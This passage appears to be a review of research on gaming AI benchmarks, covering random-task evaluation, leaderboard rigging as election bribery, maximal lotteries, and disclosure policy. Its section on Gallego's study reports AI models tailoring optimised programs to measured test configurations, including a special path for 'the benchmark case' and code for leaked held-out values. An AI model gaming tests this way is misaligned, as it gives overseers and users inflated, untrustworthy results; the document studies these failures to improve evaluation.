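B is the largest difference between two models' scores on any task. D measures how far the developer's probabilities for which task will appear are from the tasks' importance to society. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the developer expects programming 35% of the time, translation 15%, and the others 25% each, D is 0.1. With scores from 0 to 100, the shortfall is then at most 40 points. The shortfall cannot exceed B, so the formula gives no useful limit once D reaches 0.25.

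The result holds only if the developer knows about the tasks that matter, expects them in roughly the right proportions and maximises the average score. A developer who knows that the evaluator has only programming and law tasks will ignore medicine and translation, even if the evaluator picks tasks at random. The method therefore works best when developers overestimate what the evaluator can test. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators cannot always measure developers' beliefs.

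### Noise and leakage in repeated tests

A score from one random task is very noisy, so an evaluator would normally use more tasks. But in the repeated version of the model, the developer sees the tasks after each round and learns what the evaluator tends to ask. The table assumes that there are 400 relevant tasks, that the evaluator has 90 of them, and that a model's scores across tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points.

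| Tasks per round | Standard deviation of the published score | Limit on the shortfall after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 points | 10 points |
| 8 | 6.8 points | 67 points |
| 32 | 2.9 points | None |

The last column uses the proven limit, 4 × B × n / (n + 400), where n is the total number of tasks the developer has seen. The real shortfall may be much smaller. The limit assumes that the developer knows about every relevant task and starts with accurate beliefs.

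The evaluator can offset the leakage by adding tasks for abilities she has neglected, for example after users complain about failures that her tests did not predict. The faster she does this, the more tasks she can use per round, because what developers have learned goes out of date sooner. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the best number of tasks, but it adds the variance of the score, which is in squared units, to the shortfall, which is not. The answer therefore depends on the scale of the scores, and an evaluator would have to decide how much noise matters.

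A simulation to test the theory used results from 48 AI systems on the 13,542 questions of MMLU-Pro. The researchers estimated eight underlying skills from the results and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator had 90 of these tasks, covering only four skills. The simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

When the evaluator published her tasks, the developer neglected the skills they didn't test, no matter how many tasks she published. When the task was random, a developer who knew about most of the skills and had enough sample tasks built a model close to the best possible one. Over 200 rounds without correction, the shortfall grew, and it grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With correction, the shortfall rose at first and then fell.

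The simulation shows that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but no real developer took part. Correction may also be slower in practice. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of public benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### How many datasets a developer must train on

The rule for combining a leaderboard's datasets affects how easy the leaderboard is to game. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as election bribery. The datasets are voters, the models are candidates, and training on a dataset is like paying a voter to rank one candidate first. They calculate the smallest number of datasets that a developer must train on to put a given model first.

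Suppose 21 models take ten tests. On every test, the leader scores 60 and comes first, while another model scores 50 and beats half of the others. Its developer can raise its score on any test to 100 by training it on that test. The table shows how many tests the developer must train it on for it to take sole first place. It also shows Gordienko and colleagues' results for the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark with scores for 4,507 models.

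| Ranking rule | Tests needed in the example | Median number of tasks, BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3 of 10 | 13 of 24 |
| Median score | 5 of 10 | 12 of 24 |
| Pairwise majority (a model ranks above another if it does better on most tests) | 6 of 10 | 12 of 24 |
| Mean win rate (the average share of other models it beats) | 10 of 10 | 22 of 24 |

An average score is easy to game because a very large gain on a few tests can make up for a small deficit on the rest. Mean win rate limits how much each test can contribute, since the most a model can do on any test is beat every other model. On MMLU's 57 subjects, the median was 44.5 for mean win rate and 16 for the average score.

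These medians cover every model on the leaderboard, most of them far from the top. A developer whose model is already second may need only one or two datasets. The calculation also assumes that training on one dataset does not improve scores on the others. In MMLU, training on one subject's multiple-choice questions would probably improve scores on the other subjects, so the real numbers may be lower.

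Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. This offers little protection in practice, because BIG-Bench Hard has only about 17 million possible sets of tasks, which a computer can check exhaustively, and a developer could also train on all the tasks.

### Rankings that copies cannot change

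Another weakness of mean win rate is that it depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. All three have a mean win rate of 50%. If someone adds an exact copy of C, A's mean win rate falls to about 47% and B's rises to about 53%.

| Model | Average win rate before | Average win rate after | Probability in the maximal lottery before | Probability after |
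|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 47% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 50% | 53% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| C and its copy | 50% | 50% each | 1/3 | 1/3 together |

The copy puts B in first place, although A, B and C have not changed. The Bradley–Terry scores that Chatbot Arena uses would give the same order if every pair had the same number of votes.

The last two columns show a rule that copies do not affect. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Khalaf, Calmon and colleagues, starts from each pair's margin, the share of votes a model wins minus the share it loses. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability so that a model drawn with those probabilities wins at least as often as it loses against any opponent. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. Otherwise, several models may share the top group. The rule does not rank the models outside that group.

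Maximal lotteries can be very sensitive to who votes. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking voters prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3. Spanish-speaking voters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Every margin is 0.6. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, the lottery picks model 1 with 100% probability. If they cast 49%, it picks models 1 and 3 with about 49.5% probability each and model 2 with 1%. A company could therefore change the result by bringing in a few more voters from the group that helps its model.

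Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust version, which chooses the probabilities that maximise the guaranteed win rate in the least favourable group of voters. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by language. The ordinary lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 100%. The robust one gave it 36.3%, DeepSeek R1 29.7%, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick 27.4% and Claude Opus 4 6.7%. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding copies of a model, or versions that do no better against any opponent, does not change the other models' probabilities.

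That proof assumes the margins are known. With a limited number of votes, one of many copies may do better by luck, so a company could still gain by publishing several. Neither lottery corrects for Arena's private testing, where the unsuccessful versions never appear in the published votes. A rule that ignores copies also still rewards a model for winning votes through style. The robust lottery gave more than a quarter of its probability to a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had customised to please voters.

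### Gaming that nobody intended

In these models, a developer wants to raise the score. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) shows that repeatedly keeping the best-scoring program can produce gaming without any instruction to cheat.

Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up programs for graphics processors in 22 tasks, ten in scientific computing and twelve in cryptography. In each round, a model proposed a new version of a program, and the test system measured its speed and checked its output on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final program once on a held-out configuration.

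Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 (30%) did not show a similar gain on the held-out one. Gallego examined each failure:

- Nine programs had tuned their code to the measured configurations and neglected others.
- Two gave wrong results on the held-out configuration.
- Three used methods that suited the sizes or data in the measured tests but not the held-out ones.
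- Two had real improvements that could not show up because the hardware was already at its limit.

Opus, for example, added a fast path for problems where the parameter d equals 2, which it described as "the benchmark case". Its program became 8.14 times as fast on the measured configurations, but ran at 0.90 times the original speed on the held-out configuration, where d was 3. The instructions required general code and forbade fixing such values in advance. The program met these requirements by checking at run time whether d was 2.

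Programmers often optimise for the most common case, which is sensible if users mostly need that case. Here it was a fault because the task asked for a program that would also work well on other cases. Some of these faults are hard to find by reading the code. Another of Opus's programs had no special branch, but it ran at 2.10 times the original speed on the measured configurations and 0.34 times the original speed on the held-out one.

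The 30% figure leaves out four programs that passed because the instructions had revealed the held-out configuration and the models had written special code for it. Gallego reran the three affected tasks with and without the revealing details. Without them, all four cases of special code that depended on the leak disappeared. The number of passes rose only from seven to eight out of nine, but GPT-5.5's program for one cryptographic task went from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times, so the leak had hidden a real failure.

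Removing the details did not prevent guessing. On another task, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the held-out configuration because its value was a common cryptographic standard. Gallego recommends using held-out values that a model cannot list in advance, such as an unusual problem size, and measuring speed as well as correctness. Changing the distribution of input data can also expose programs that fit the test data without checking for particular values.

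The rates are rough because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task only once. In three repeated runs, one program's good result recurred, another failed again but used a different shortcut, and one of the original speed gains did not recur. A language model graded the failures, and a second model agreed with it on 15 of 21 cases.

Gallego also proves that even telling a model whether its new program beats the old one leaks information about the test. With ten rounds of such feedback, it would take about 530 randomly chosen configurations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured score is too high by at most a tenth of the scoring range. The real tests used about three, with much more detailed feedback. The held-out result is more trustworthy because Gallego used that configuration only once, after the selection. If developers could retry until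 they passed, they would end up fitting the held-out configuration too.

### What to keep secret

Secrecy can reduce gaming, but it also makes an evaluator's mistakes harder to find. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations use the risk of gaming to justify more secrecy than they need. An organisation may also keep its method secret to hide bias or careless work. The paper is mainly about decisions about people, such as loans and job applications.

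They argue that publishing a detail can seriously increase harmful gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The proxy is imperfect enough to leave room for gaming.
2. The detail concerns something that people can change to improve their result.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change improves the result without improving the quality that the decision is about.

A lender could safely reveal that it considers age, since applicants cannot change it. Publishing the topics of a mathematics exam is also harmless if students respond by learning the mathematics.

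Cofone and Strandburg conclude that a good proxy is usually hard to game, because the quality it measures normally causes the good score. That is a reasonable default, but past accuracy does not prove that quality causes the score. In Frankel and Kartik's model, x measures relevance perfectly when ratings ignore it, but explains only half of the variation in relevance when ratings give it a weight of 1. Publishing a proxy is therefore risky when people can raise the score without improving quality. An evaluator can check for this by trying to do it, as Dubois and colleagues did by asking models for longer answers.

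AI developers also meet the second and third conditions more easily than most people do. A developer can train and test many versions of a model to see which scores best, but a job applicant can't do the same with her work history. Cofone and Strandburg's argument is therefore less reassuring about publishing a benchmark's questions than about publishing loan criteria.

One recommendation is to disclose different information to different audiences. An organisation can publish its error rates without helping anyone to game its decisions, and show more sensitive details to an auditor. Large differences in error rates between social groups would then be a reason to demand further disclosure.

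Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose a similar division for AI. They would keep a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring thresholds, but publish its design, including what it is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They base this on the SAT, the American college admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. They think full secrecy could undermine trust, especially when a company both runs a benchmark and sells services to the developers it evaluates.

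A public design can still weaken the incentive that random tasks create in *Strategic Evaluation*. If it shows that a benchmark covers programming and law but not medicine, a developer has less reason to train for medicine. Gallego's leaked configurations show the same problem on a smaller scale. An evaluator can reduce this risk by describing all the abilities she wants to measure without revealing which ones her current tasks cover. But outsiders then cannot check whether the benchmark covers them all, so an auditor would need to see the private tasks.

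Keeping questions private also makes bad ones harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because its main set of tasks was public. An evaluator could publish questions after replacing them, which would let others check her past tests without seeing the current one.
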